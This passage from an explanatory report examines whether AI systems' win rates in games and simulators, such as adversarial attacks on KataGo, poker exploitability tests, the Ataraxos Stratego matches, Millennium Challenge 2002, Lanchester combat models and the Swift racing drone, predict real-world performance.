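| Nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Different network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exploited a new weakness, in which KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones and then cannot legally recapture. The other attacks were variations on the ring. A human who has learned to defend against one ring has little trouble with the rest, but the networks did not generalise this way. Because the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may never explore positions that it has learned to misjudge.

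The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of its games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes few resources, and they think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. The conference version of their paper (Tseng et al., 2025) still concludes that none of the three defences withstands an attacker that adapts.

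After repairing a system, a developer will naturally test it against the attack that prompted the repair. In Go, a repaired system could win every game of that test and still lose most of its games to the next attacker. Testers therefore need to train a new attacker against the repaired system and state how much computing power they gave the attacker.

### Poker programs that were nearly equal

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) found that two programs can perform similarly in competition but differ substantially in how much a well-prepared opponent could win from them. The paper studied two-player no-limit Texas hold'em and measured results in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 of these units per hand.

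They wrote an opponent called local best response, which works in three steps:

1. It lists every pair of private cards the program could hold, 1,326 in all before excluding cards it can see, and treats them as equally likely.
2. Each time the program acts, it asks how often the program would act that way with each pair, and updates the probabilities. If the program raises with one pair 80% of the time and with another 20% of the time, a raise makes the first pair four times as likely relative to the second.
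3. It chooses the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards.

Lisý and Bowling tested two of the top three programs from the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition against an opponent that looks only one action ahead. A perfect opponent would do at least as well against them.

| Program | Result in the competition | Minimum exploitability found |
|---|---|---|
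| Slumbot | Second, losing 12 units per hand to the winner | 4,020 |
| Act1 | Third, losing 17 units per hand on average to the top two | 3,302 |

The top three programs beat one another by fewer than 24 units per hand, but local best response won more than 3,000 per hand from both Slumbot and Act1. Either program would have lost far less by folding every hand. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but lost more than Act1 did to local best response.

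That reversal is weaker evidence than the size of the losses, because both figures are minimums and a better opponent might find more weaknesses in Act1. The method can badly underestimate a program's weaknesses. In one restricted test, it lost 536 units per hand to a program that a true best response would have beaten by 90 units per hand.

Much of the weakness came from grouping similar hands together and treating each group as a single hand, which made the game small enough for the programs to solve. Their rivals used the same shortcut, so the competition couldn't show how much it weakened their play. AI systems tested only against others built on the same simplified picture of a war could likewise share a weakness that the tests don't expose.

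Lisý and Bowling gave their opponent an advantage that no human has: it could see how the program would play every possible hand. A person at the table sees only the bets and whatever cards the players turn over. Exploitability measures the worst case, which a real opponent might take years to find or never find. Tuomas Sandholm's Libratus, a later program from the researchers who built the 2016 winner, beat top professionals.

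### A champion with three weeks to prepare

Ataraxos, the Stratego program mentioned earlier, provides the best evidence here that a high win rate can survive a determined human opponent. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, 2025) spread its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, over three weeks. They told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, and they gave him time between games to rest and plan. They paid him $1,000 to take part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

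Niemeijer could therefore try an idea, study what happened and return with a better one, while Ataraxos kept the same strategy throughout. Another former world champion, Vincent de Boer, considered this a large handicap for the program. Ataraxos still won 15 games, lost one and drew four. If the players were equally strong, its chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would be 17/65,536, or about 0.03%. This calculation assumes the games were independent, but Sokota and colleagues point out that they were not, because Niemeijer changed his strategy as he learned.

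A single match would have shown much less, because Niemeijer might have been tired or unlucky and would have had no chance to use anything he discovered. A series against one person could also overstate a program's strength if its play happened to work well against his style, so a second test is useful. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against people attending the event, which gives a Wilson interval of about 84% to 99% for its win rate. The researchers then built a version for Barrage Stratego, which uses eight pieces a side instead of 40. That version won all four of its 50-game series against three leading players, including two series against the top-ranked one.

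The way Ataraxos works also gives some reason to expect it to resist study. It has three main parts:

- **Self-play.** One network learns to arrange the pieces and another learns to move them. During training, penalties discourage both networks from becoming too predictable, and limits on the size of each update stop them from lurching between strategies. The penalties shrink as training goes on. When the researchers reduced them too quickly, the program stopped improving and often became easy to exploit.
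- **A belief network.** This network estimates which hidden piece is which, given everything the player has seen. It learned from self-play games, where the researchers could check its guesses against the real pieces.
- **Search.** Before each move, Ataraxos draws possible arrangements of the hidden pieces from the belief network. It plays out each candidate move for up to 40 turns, compares the results, and adjusts its probabilities for that one decision. It then picks its move at random according to those probabilities.

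An opponent who memorises one of its games can't count on seeing the same moves again. KataGo's training had no comparable safeguard against a hidden weakness involving rings of stones. Both Go teams suggested that methods developed for Stratego might be more robust.

However, nobody in these matches attacked Ataraxos the way Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo. Niemeijer had 20 games and no access to Ataraxos's networks, while the Go attackers trained a program over a huge number of games to beat KataGo. Until then, KataGo had also done extremely well against humans. The Stratego results are strong evidence that an expert can't find a winning counter-strategy in three weeks, but weaker evidence that no such strategy exists. The obvious next test would be a similar attack on Ataraxos.

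### Millennium Challenge 2002

Military exercises can also limit what an opponent may exploit. U.S. Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge in July and August 2002 to test new ideas about fast, coordinated warfare. More than 13,500 personnel took part, some in live exercises and others in linked computer simulations. In the scenario, set in 2007, a US force called Blue confronted a rogue commander in the Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played that commander and led the opposing side, Red.

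Van Riper knew that Blue could intercept radio and telephone traffic, so he sent sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal aircraft with lights. Blue appeared determined to attack, so he decided to strike first. Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that missiles from commercial ships and radio-silent aircraft sank 19 US ships, including the carrier, within ten minutes.

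The organisers restored most of the fleet and continued the exercise. Van Riper described this in a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. The control group ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that the group had reached this figure by working backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to carry on.

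From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave instructions directly to his chief of staff. Controllers ordered some of Red's air-defence radars to switch on so that Blue could find and attack them, and planned to turn off any that survived. They later scripted the surrender of Red's troops on two islands because Blue lacked the forces to take all four of its target islands. They also refused Van Riper's request to use chemical weapons if Blue invaded. Van Riper's report says Red could not start combat during the night shift, which the organisers had too few staff to run fully. Some newspaper accounts mention the ban without limiting it to the night shift.

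General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, defended Millennium Challenge at a Pentagon briefing. In the transcript, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), he argued that it was an experiment to test concepts for the future, and that Van Riper had looked at it as an exercise, which assesses how well forces carry out their current doctrine. Live troops were waiting, and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the findings in advance, though he regretted having promised "free play".

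He also gave reasons to doubt Red's early victory. The real ships had to stay in approved training lanes near the coast, and the simulation copied their positions, so the simulated fleet sat close to shore instead of over the horizon. Technicians had also switched off the ships' simulated defences because they kept firing at civilian traffic. Kernan accepted that this might have contributed to the losses.

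Van Riper's report gives some contrary evidence. A retired naval officer who assessed the attack found that Blue's simulated missiles had been unable to shoot down air-launched missiles. He removed all the hits by air-launched missiles and concluded that Blue would have lost just one ship fewer. But his correction didn't address the fleet's position near the coast. The simulation favoured Blue in other ways. For example, Blue fired 67 more ballistic missile interceptors than would have existed, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.

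Red's attack is therefore poor evidence of how many ships a real fleet would have lost. It is better evidence that Blue's planners had overlooked an opponent who could plan around electronic interception, which Blue kept relying on. Blue's later success is worth very little as evidence because Red could no longer choose its own response. A table that recorded a loss followed by a win would leave out these differences.

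Kernan had good practical reasons for intervening, and an organiser may have to restart a game to finish the programme. But the organisers should then report both games and state what they changed between them. Anyone who quotes an AI system's win rate from a military exercise should also be able to say whether the opponent was free to win.

### Outside the rules

Even a system with zero exploitability is safe only within the rules of its game. The formula takes the maximum over every strategy the rules allow, and a real opponent can use others. The Go attackers could only place a stone or pass, while Red in Millennium Challenge had chemical weapons that the director would not let it use. Kernan explained that in a real war, US forces would have waited for the contamination to clear or landed somewhere else. The exercise had no time for either, so it couldn't show how much such a delay would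 have hurt Blue.

An enemy can also take options away. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play agents in small games, mostly simplified poker, against an adversary that could block some of their moves. Blocking carefully chosen moves did more harm than blocking moves at random. Within one family of poker games, it did 2.2 times as much harm in the smallest game and 4.8 times as much in the largest. Further training didn't restore the agents' performance. These games are tiny compared with a war, but an enemy can restrict options in much the same way by jamming a satellite link or persuading an ally to close its airfields.

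Opponents may also want something that isn't part of the victory condition. A government that expects to lose every battle might still fight to prolong the war until its enemy's voters tire of it. Or it may prefer not to fight at all. Van Riper's commander offered talks and ceasefires, and Blue rejected every one. Van Riper accepted that the organisers couldn't let negotiations succeed, because a settlement would have ended the exercise before the troops landed.

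## Have combat models and wargames predicted real wars?

Combat models and wargames have sometimes matched real wars, but rarely well enough to justify trusting a simulated win rate. The casualty equations in many models are a poor fit for the best-recorded campaigns of the Second World War. When the Dupuy Institute tested a model on 76 real battles, it predicted the winner little better than a rule that the larger side always wins. It improved only after the testers corrected it using the actual results. Human wargames have anticipated parts of some wars, including Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but people mostly remember the games that proved accurate.

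### Checking a model

Military analysts approve a model in three stages, called verification, validation and accreditation. Paul Davis (1992), in *Generalizing Concepts and Methods of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, gives a very simple example of a model, the formula for the height of a falling object:

Y(t) = Y(0) − ½gt²

Here Y(0) is the starting height, t is the time and g is the strength of gravity. Verification checks that the program does what its designer intended, and would catch an error such as entering g in metres when the heights are in feet. Validation compares the formula with the real world. The formula ignores air resistance, so it is good enough for a cannonball falling from a tower but not for a feather. Accreditation is a decision by the people overseeing a study that the model is suitable for it. Davis wants them to add instructions, such as which conclusions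 the analysts should not try to draw.

A wargame can pass verification and still misrepresent war. To validate it, analysts can compare its results with historical battles, field tests, laboratory data or exercises. They can also compare it with expert opinion, military doctrine or other models, but these may share its mistakes. Davis thought the work had long been underfunded. He estimated that all three stages could make up 20% of the cost of developing a model, and that serious independent verification alone could take six months.

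Validation depends on the use, so it makes little sense to call a simulator "validated" without naming the use. Data from missile tests might validate a naval simulator's missile ranges, but they wouldn't show whether its simulated crews give up too easily.

In the Dupuy Institute's *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (2017), the historian Trevor Dupuy argued that a model is valid only if it consistently reproduces who won a number of historical battles, how many casualties each side took and how fast the attacker advanced. He accepted that historical records are imprecise but saw no substitute for them.

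### Lanchester's laws

Many combat models calculate casualties with equations that Frederick Lanchester in Britain and M. Osipov in Russia developed around the time of the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the best-known result, the square law. Suppose R red units fight G green units, each red unit destroys r green units per hour, and each green unit destroys g red units per hour. Then

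dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. If it starts above zero, Green runs out of units first and Red wins. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. The numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also takes longer to destroy.

In MacKay's example, Red has twice as many units but each green unit is three times as effective. With 2,000 red units, 1,000 green units, r = 1 and g = 3, Red's strength is 1 × 2,000², or 4 million, and Green's is 3 × 1,000², or 3 million. Red wins with √1,000,000 = 1,000 units left.

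The square law assumes that everyone aims at a particular enemy. Lanchester's linear law covers unaimed fire, such as shelling an area, which hits more often when the area contains more enemies. Each side's losses then depend on R multiplied by G. If green units are still three times as effective, Green destroys three red units for each one it loses. It loses about 667 units destroying all 2,000 red units, and wins with about 333 left.

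Which of the two armies wins therefore depends on which equation the programmer chose. An AI that always prefers numbers to quality could have a very high win rate in one simulator and a very low one in the other.

### The Ardennes and Kursk

Researchers need daily strengths and losses for both sides to test these laws, and such records are rare. Two databases made such tests possible in the 1990s, one covering the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 and the other the 1943 tank battle at Kursk on the Eastern Front.

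*Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign* (Bracken, 1995) combined troops, tanks, armoured carriers and artillery into one measure of strength and found that Lanchester's linear law fitted the ten days it analysed of the 32-day campaign. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) used all 32 days, added air sorties and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted.

Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, explained why earlier researchers had disagreed. Many versions of the equations fit the data about equally well, so a small change in method can change which one fits best. None of the basic laws fits particularly well. These include a third, the logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend on its own size and not on the enemy's.

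R² is the share of the day-to-day variation in losses that an equation accounts for. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than guessing the average loss every day. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, report that Lucas and Turkes found values of about 0.3 for the Ardennes and 0.1 for Kursk, with little difference between the three laws.

They also describe a more successful attempt by Lucas and Dinges, who counted only the troops in action at Kursk each day. This raised the linear law's R² to 0.62. When Lucas and Dinges split the battle into four phases, such as German attacks on prepared defences and the German withdrawal, all three laws reached about 0.8. But so did a method that used no Lanchester law and estimated each day's losses as the average for its phase. The kind of fighting under way seems to have been much more useful for estimating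 losses than the number of soldiers on each side.

Pincombe and colleagues found a possible reason. They multiplied the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans used each day by the number of Soviet soldiers, and the result had a correlation of 0.89 with Soviet losses. The linear law would predict this if having more German soldiers meant the Germans used more ammunition, but from the fourth day onwards the two were unrelated.

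Two campaigns from more than 80 years ago are too little evidence to discredit every simulator, and many modern simulators track individual ships and missiles instead of whole armies. But the test was easier than prediction, because the researchers chose the equations' coefficients after seeing the losses.

### A test on 76 battles

The Dupuy Institute, a military research organisation, sells a more detailed model called the Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model. Its developers had checked an earlier version mainly against battles between divisions, which have many thousands of soldiers. In 1996 the institute's Christopher Lawrence began testing it on battalion-sized fights, most of which involved fewer than 2,000 people on at least one side. He used 76 engagements, with 23 from the First World War, 23 from the Second World War and 30 from later conflicts.

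Lawrence (1997), in *Validating A Combat Model (Part IV)*, describes the procedure:

1. The testers ran each battle with the historical forces, treating the two sides' troops as equally good.
2. They compared the result with what had happened, and calculated a "combat effectiveness value" to account for the difference. A value of 2 for the British, for instance, means that they fought as if they had twice the combat power that their numbers and weapons implied.
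3. They ran the battle again with that value.

On the first run, the model correctly predicted the winner in 68% of the battles. Always picking the larger side would have been right in 67%, a difference of about one battle in 76. In the First World War battles, the model was right in 57%, while picking the larger side would have been right in 74%. On the second run, the model was right in 84% of all the battles.

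The 84% figure is not a prediction rate, because the correction came from the outcomes the model was supposed to predict. Lawrence acknowledged this but argued that the second run is still meaningful if an army's value stays fairly steady from one battle to the next. British values did so in the Falklands, where the British needed 2.4 at Goose Green, 2.3 at Mount Longdon, 1.9 at Tumbledown and 1.7 at Two Sisters, so an analyst could have used one of these battles to help predict another. At Chaudun in 1918, by contrast, the Americans needed a value of 2.5, which Lawrence called "outrageously high" and could not explain.

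The model looked best on battles after 1945. The larger side won only 47% of these, while the second run was right in 97%, which suggests that troop quality often decided the outcome. But nobody can calculate an effectiveness value for two armies that have not yet fought each other, and those are often the armies a government most wants advice about.

Some of the model's errors were in battles whose winner was hard to decide. At Bouresches in 1918, the attackers advanced a kilometre but achieved slightly less of their mission than the defenders did of theirs. The database records a draw, but the model predicted an attacker's victory, and Lawrence says historians could reasonably call it that. At Edson's Ridge on Guadalcanal, the Japanese advanced two kilometres, took heavy losses and failed in their mission. The model predicted a win for the defending Marines, which Lawrence thought was probably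 correct, but the prediction counted as a miss. Any win rate depends on similar judgements, which a game designer makes in advance by writing a victory condition.

The casualty predictions were worse. According to the Dupuy Institute, attackers lost 9.5% of their force on average, compared with a predicted 5.75%, and defenders lost 26.6%, compared with a predicted 17.9%. The predictions were too low even though the testers had multiplied all the model's First World War losses by four, because they knew from experience that it would otherwise be far too low.

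At Tu-Vu in Indochina, 7,000 Viet Minh attacked 420 Moroccan defenders and won, losing 1,200 men to the defenders' 250. The model predicted that the defenders would win, with 208 attackers and 140 defenders lost. It had no way to represent an army that would keep attacking however many men it lost. Lawrence later multiplied the predicted losses on both sides by 2.5 when one side fought this way, a figure he took from seven battles against the Japanese. To his surprise, it also worked for the later wars in Asia, which is better evidence than a good fit to the seven battles he took it from.

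The test was not fully independent because Lawrence worked for the company that sold the model, and it used only battles for which researchers already had data. But different historians had assembled the data for other purposes, the testers did not tune the model beforehand, and the institute published each miss.

Few models seem to have had even this much testing. In the Dupuy Institute's *Battles versus Campaigns (for Validation)* (2019), Lawrence describes an Army test that compared only one model's overall results with those of the Ardennes campaign. The Kursk data would allow about 900 checks, one for each division on each day. A later Dupuy Institute post discusses a check of another model against just three historical cases, which was still more than the writer had seen anyone else do in 25 years.

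### The "base of sand"

Davis and Blumenthal (1991), both insiders, argued in *The Base of Sand Problem* that the whole field had this problem. They drew on a workshop of scientists who had built and used military models, and described the Pentagon's approach to combat modelling as "fatally flawed". In their view, officials cared a great deal about faster computers and better displays, and far too little about whether the models were right.

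They gave several examples of what this led to:

- Some organisations accepted a new model if it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster.
- Many models calculated casualties in great detail but hid command decisions, tactics and strategy among their input data. Historically, these had done much to decide wars.
- Officers "learned" from large wargames that an attack fails without a big advantage in numbers, because the models gave too little credit for surprise and fast manoeuvre.
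- When NATO wanted to know in 1989 how small its forces in Europe could safely become, analysts' estimates ranged from 15 to 45 divisions.

An AI trained in one of those wargames would learn the same lesson about attacking as the officers did, probably more thoroughly, and its win rate would rise as it learned.

Davis and Blumenthal proposed a new Office of Military Science to pay for historical research, experiments and comparisons between models. They thought each study's sponsor should judge whether a model suited the question, so they didn't want the office to certify models.

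Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, recommended running a model under many combinations of assumptions and looking for conclusions that hold across them, instead of seeking a single trustworthy prediction. Analysts could then call a model "valid for exploratory analysis" even if nobody should use it to forecast a battle.

The dispute over testing continued in December 2018, when three Army analysts defended the field's methods in the journal *Phalanx*, partly in reply to a Dupuy Institute post that had revived the phrase "base of sand". Lawrence answered that they had never said whether the problem still existed. He saw no significant improvement and thought the field had regressed in some cases. His institute sells a rival model and so has an interest in the argument, but its critics could settle the point by publishing their own validation results.

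Some of the difficulty will remain however much the Pentagon spends. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar point out in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (2025) that data about future wars are incomplete and speculative. A model of a large campaign must assume how an enemy will behave and how untested weapons will perform, and these assumptions are often deep in the code, where players can't see them.

### When extra troops lose the battle

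*Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa, 1991) showed that in a simple combat model, giving one side more troops could make it lose a battle it would otherwise have won. This is a serious problem for the argument, which analysts sometimes make, that an unvalidated model can rank plans correctly even if its numbers are wrong. They reason that if the model overstates losses, it does so for every plan, so the better plan should still come out ahead.

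The cause was a common kind of rule, in which a commander calls for reinforcements when the battle reaches a certain state. Suppose Blue has 100 troops and follows these rules:

- Each hour, each side loses a tenth of the number of enemy troops.
- Blue calls for 300 reinforcements as soon as Red outnumbers it by three to one, and they arrive two hours later.
- Blue retreats if it has fewer than 50 troops left at the end of an hour, counting any reinforcements that have just arrived.

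If Red attacks with 290 troops, it outnumbers Blue by slightly less than three to one, so Blue waits. After an hour Blue has 71 troops and calls for help. After two hours, with the reinforcements still an hour away, Blue is down to 43 troops and retreats, so Red wins.

If Red attacks with 300 troops, Blue calls for help at once. After two hours Blue has 41 troops left, but the 300 reinforcements arrive, giving it 341 against Red's 283. Blue goes on to win, whereas Red would have won if it had attacked with ten fewer troops.

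The original model produced a much stranger pattern with 450 Blue troops, where the winner switched back and forth many times as Red's starting force grew from 700 to 1,800. With 900 Blue troops, the result was orderly, and Red began to win at about 2,800. An analyst who tested only the 900-troop case would not have known that the model could behave so erratically.

This directly undermines the ranking of plans. If plan B is plan A with an extra battalion, the simulator may rank it lower because of exactly when a rule takes effect. Searching through thousands of plans worsens the problem because it tends to pick plans that happen to fall on the favorable side of such a threshold. More runs won't help if the model has no randomness. Dewar and colleagues also showed that larger and more complex models can have the same problem.

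Real wars may contain similar reversals. For example, a bigger attack can alarm an enemy into mobilising sooner, and a good adviser should warn about that. But no commander could plan around a victory that depends on having 290 troops instead of 300, because nobody knows battlefield numbers that precisely. A sensible check is to run the plan many times with small random changes to the inputs and report how often it wins. In the original model, this usually smoothed out most of the reversals, though some versions made them worse on certain measures.

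### Wargames and the wars that followed

Human players can supply some of the surprise, politics and bad judgement that equations leave out. In February 2022, Marine Corps University ran a four-day wargame of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, and the real invasion began within two weeks. In *The Wargame Before the War*, Lacey, Barrick and Barrick (2022) compared the game with the invasion on the fifth day of the war. One of the three had run the game, and the other two had commanded the Russian and Ukrainian forces in it.

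The game predicted a good deal correctly. Its Russian forces bypassed Kharkiv to the north, headed for the bend in the Dnieper River, and advanced fastest out of Crimea, much as the real ones did. The Russian player also held back most of his firepower in the hope of a quick surrender. The real Russian army held back too, which surprised the many Western analysts who had expected a massive bombardment.

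The game differed most from the real war in the air. Russia had practically wiped out the Ukrainian air force by the third day of the game, but Ukraine was reportedly still flying more than 30 sorties a day on the fifth day of the war. The number of Russian strikes in the first 24 hours was almost the same in both, but the players aimed theirs at aircraft and air defences, whereas Russia seems to have spread its strikes over many kinds of target. Because Russia doesn't seem to have made the attack that the players made, the comparison can't show whether the game's rules for air strikes were wrong.

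Lacey and colleagues judged their own game generously. They gave it some credit for events that the players had only discussed, and they wrote that almost nothing in the war had surprised anyone involved. Still, they had played the game before the invasion and published the misses along with the hits, so their account is much better evidence than a story told years later.

About a month into the war, the same team extended the game to cover a full year. According to Modern War Institute's *Wargaming a Long War*, they first expected Russia to wear Ukraine down and occupy the whole country, but after playing the game they forecast a stalemate with heavy losses. They were right that Russia would not conquer Ukraine that year. They also concluded that Ukraine would be unable to take back its lost territory, but it recaptured most of the occupied Kharkiv region in September and the city of Kherson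 in November.

Some of the second game's results depended on rough guesses. The team assumed that Ukraine had 50 armed drones in the air and that one in ten destroyed a vehicle each day, or 150 vehicles a month. They thought the true figure was probably much higher. If so, every later turn started with too many Russian vehicles.

A much older case shows how easily a story about a wargame can mislead. In May 1942, Japanese officers rehearsed their attack on Midway. According to a post-war account by two Japanese naval officers, an umpire rolled dice and ruled that American land-based bombers had scored nine hits and sunk two Japanese carriers. Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was presiding, cut the hits to three and saved one of the carriers. The other carrier later returned to the game, much as Blue's fleet did in Millennium Challenge. In the real battle a month later, Japan lost four carriers.

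In the real battle, aircraft from American carriers destroyed the Japanese carriers, and the bombers based on Midway hit none of them. Ugaki's ruling on the bombers was therefore closer to the actual result than the dice roll was. The game correctly showed that the carriers were in danger, but not where the danger would come from. This complicates the story people often tell, in which an arrogant admiral ignored a warning.

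Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. Before the 1991 Gulf War, public estimates of American casualties commonly ran into the thousands, but enemy action killed fewer than 150 Americans and wounded fewer than 500. Davis and Blumenthal wrote during the war that detailed models often predicted higher loss rates than any in history. They also wrote that in November 1990, when the United States was considering an attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most analysts' models dealt almost entirely with defence.

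The most famous success is the US Naval War College's series of games between the world wars. Admiral Chester Nimitz later said that because of them "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikaze attacks. He also said that many people had played the war with Japan in many different ways. That makes the success less impressive as prediction. If each of 50 independent games has a 5% chance of closely resembling the real war, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. People then remember the game that matched and forget the rest. To find out how well wargames predict, researchers would have to list the games and their forecasts before a war, then score them all.

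### Insight and repetition

Many professional wargamers would say that games shouldn't be judged by how well they predict wars. Compton and colleagues, who run games at the Naval War College, write that wargames are "not predictive models" and cannot produce statistically significant forecasts. They value games for what people do when a plan fails, and for the arguments they have about it. Games helped Nimitz's officers think in advance about problems they later met in the Pacific, and could have done so even if every game had ended differently from the war.

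On this view, computer adjudication can do harm because players are more likely to accept a ruling from a computer than from a human umpire, even though the computer's ruling may rest on weaker assumptions. If an umpire rules that a carrier has survived a missile attack, the players can ask why and object. Compton and colleagues also fear that players will try to "beat the machine" instead of thinking about the enemy. An AI that plays a simulator millions of times is trying to beat the machine, and a high win rate shows that it has succeeded.

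There is a reasonable case that repeated wargames can still be useful to planners. The result of a single game depends on the scenario, the players' choices and luck, and nobody can tell which of them produced it. Repeating the game with different players and assumptions helps to separate them, which is why the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, played its game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. If the invasion fails in nearly every version except those where the United States can't use its bases in Japan, planners have learned that the bases matter, even if they don't trust the exact share of games that China won.

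AI players make this kind of repetition easy, but it can't correct an error that all the versions share, such as the overrated missile described earlier.

### What an unvalidated model is good for

Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, offers a useful way to decide how much weight such results deserve. By a "bad model" he means one that data contradict, that is grossly implausible in some respect, or that nobody has been able to test. He thought most military combat models belonged in this group. He nevertheless found six legitimate uses for them, and a win rate means something different in each:

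| Use of the model | What a win rate can support |
|---|---|
| Keeping track of data | Nothing about strategy |
| Running part of an automatic system | Little, since the system's real results are the test |
| Arguing from an easier case to a harder one | Rejecting a system that fails even the easier case |
| Helping people think | Choosing which plans to examine further |
| Illustrating an idea to win support for it | Nothing beyond the illustration |
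| Training people | Choosing a tough opponent |

JANUS is a combat simulation in which new weapons work exactly as their makers promise. A colleague of Hodges defended it by arguing that a weapon that disappoints under these easier conditions will also disappoint in a real war, where it will break down too. But a weapon that does well in JANUS may still be a bad purchase.

The same reasoning applies to an AI adviser. If a system loses to a simple script even with accurate maps and units that always obey, commanders have good reason to reject it. Winning under those conditions shows only that the system can pass a test easier than war. This reasoning holds only if the simulator is easier than war in every way that matters. For example, a script with unrealistically good information could defeat a system that would do well against a real enemy.

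Helping people think is probably the most common use. Hodges warns that in this role "a bad model can suggest, but it cannot reveal truth". If a simulator favours a surprising plan, the staff should find out why and then look for evidence outside the simulator. Hodges compares a combat model with his 15-year-old nephew, who could fill in blank briefing charts with made-up numbers. Researchers would throw away the charts they couldn't explain and keep the rest as suggestions. The nephew would cost much less than the model but produce more useless charts.

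Training can even benefit from a lack of realism. The US Army's National Training Center gives visiting brigades an opponent that is deliberately better than most real enemies, so that every mistake has consequences. Likewise, the Marine Corps's Mindgame agent could be very good for training without resembling any real navy. It should be judged by whether people who have trained against it make better decisions afterwards.

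### Wargames as tests of commanders

The Pentagon's Joint Warfighter Evaluation would use wargame performance to help decide which colonels and Navy captains become generals and admirals. According to a note by Bill Davis, it is meant to show whether they can "fight, adapt, and win", and to give career records less weight in promotion. Besides digital wargames, the services may use written exams, interactive simulations and evaluations that involve AI.

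The link between wargame scores and success in a real command is unproven. It is plausible, because wargames test how officers decide under pressure with incomplete information, which a file of past reports can't do. But it would be hard to prove, because few officers ever command large forces in a major war, and those few face different enemies with different resources. Their results also depend on more than their skill, since the task may be impossible or the enemy incompetent.

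Using the scores to decide promotions would make it harder to tell whether they predict performance. Suppose 1,000 colonels take the test and the services promote the 100 with the highest scores. Nobody will learn how the other 900 would have performed as generals, and the 100 will have such similar scores that any link with later performance will be hard to see. The services could avoid this by giving the test for several years without showing the scores to promotion boards, then comparing the scores with how the officers did in large exercises and senior posts. This would show whether the score adds anything to what the boards already know, though it would still fall short of evidence from war.

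## When does success in a simulator carry over to the real world?

Success in a simulator carries over best when developers can test the real system, correct the simulator and test again. Racing drones that learned to fly in simulation have beaten human champions on real tracks. An AI beat a fighter pilot 5–0 in a simulator in 2020, and similar systems have since flown a real jet, but the results of their real dogfights are secret. Trading algorithms' success on past prices has predicted almost nothing about their later returns. Simulating a war or crisis has the added difficulty of predicting what people will do.

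### How racing drones crossed the gap

In drone racing, pilots steer small four-propeller aircraft through a series of gates at speeds that can reach 100 km/h or more, using video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an AI that learned to race by trial and error in a simulator. Systems trained this way often fly badly at first in the real world, because the real drone doesn't respond exactly as the simulated one did and motion blur causes errors in its position estimates.

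Engineers have three main ways to narrow this sim-to-real gap. They can measure the real system, such as by recording how much drag the drone produces at each speed, and put the measurements into the simulator. They can randomise the simulator, changing the drone's drag or motor strength from one training run to the next so the AI can't rely on exact values. Or they can fine-tune the AI, giving it extra training based on data from real flights.

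Swift's developers measured how real flights differed from the simulator, then corrected the simulator and fine-tuned Swift in it. They had an early version fly the full three-lap race three times, for about 50 seconds in all, while motion-capture cameras recorded its exact position, and compared the recording with the simulator's predictions. To correct the drone's simulated movement, they added the average error from the five most similar moments in the recording. The drone's mistakes about its own position were more random, so they used a statistical model to generate similar ones. Swift then trained in the corrected simulator for a fifth as many steps as in its original training.

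To see how much these corrections mattered, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with three other methods in several versions of the simulator. In the simplest version, with idealised physics and perfect knowledge of the drone's position, all four methods completed the track, and the fastest was one that followed a precomputed path. When the researchers made either the physics or the position data realistic, Swift slowed down only slightly, but none of the other methods could finish a lap. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair, because only Swift had learned from real flights. Still, choosing the fastest method in the simplest simulator would have meant choosing one that crashed in the more realistic versions.

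Swift then raced three human champions on a real track, after each had practised there for a week. It won 15 of 25 races, beating Alex Vanover 5–4, Thomas Bitmatta 4–3 and Marvin Schaepper 6–3, and recorded the fastest time by half a second. The races show that skill learned in a simulator carried over well enough to compete with the champions. They don't on their own show that Swift was better than the champions as a group, because the 95% Wilson interval for its win rate is 41% to 77%.

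Swift was slower than its opponent in only two of its ten defeats. It hit a gate in four and collided with the other drone in the remaining four. It had no information about its opponent, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind. It also depended on the track looking much as it had during training.

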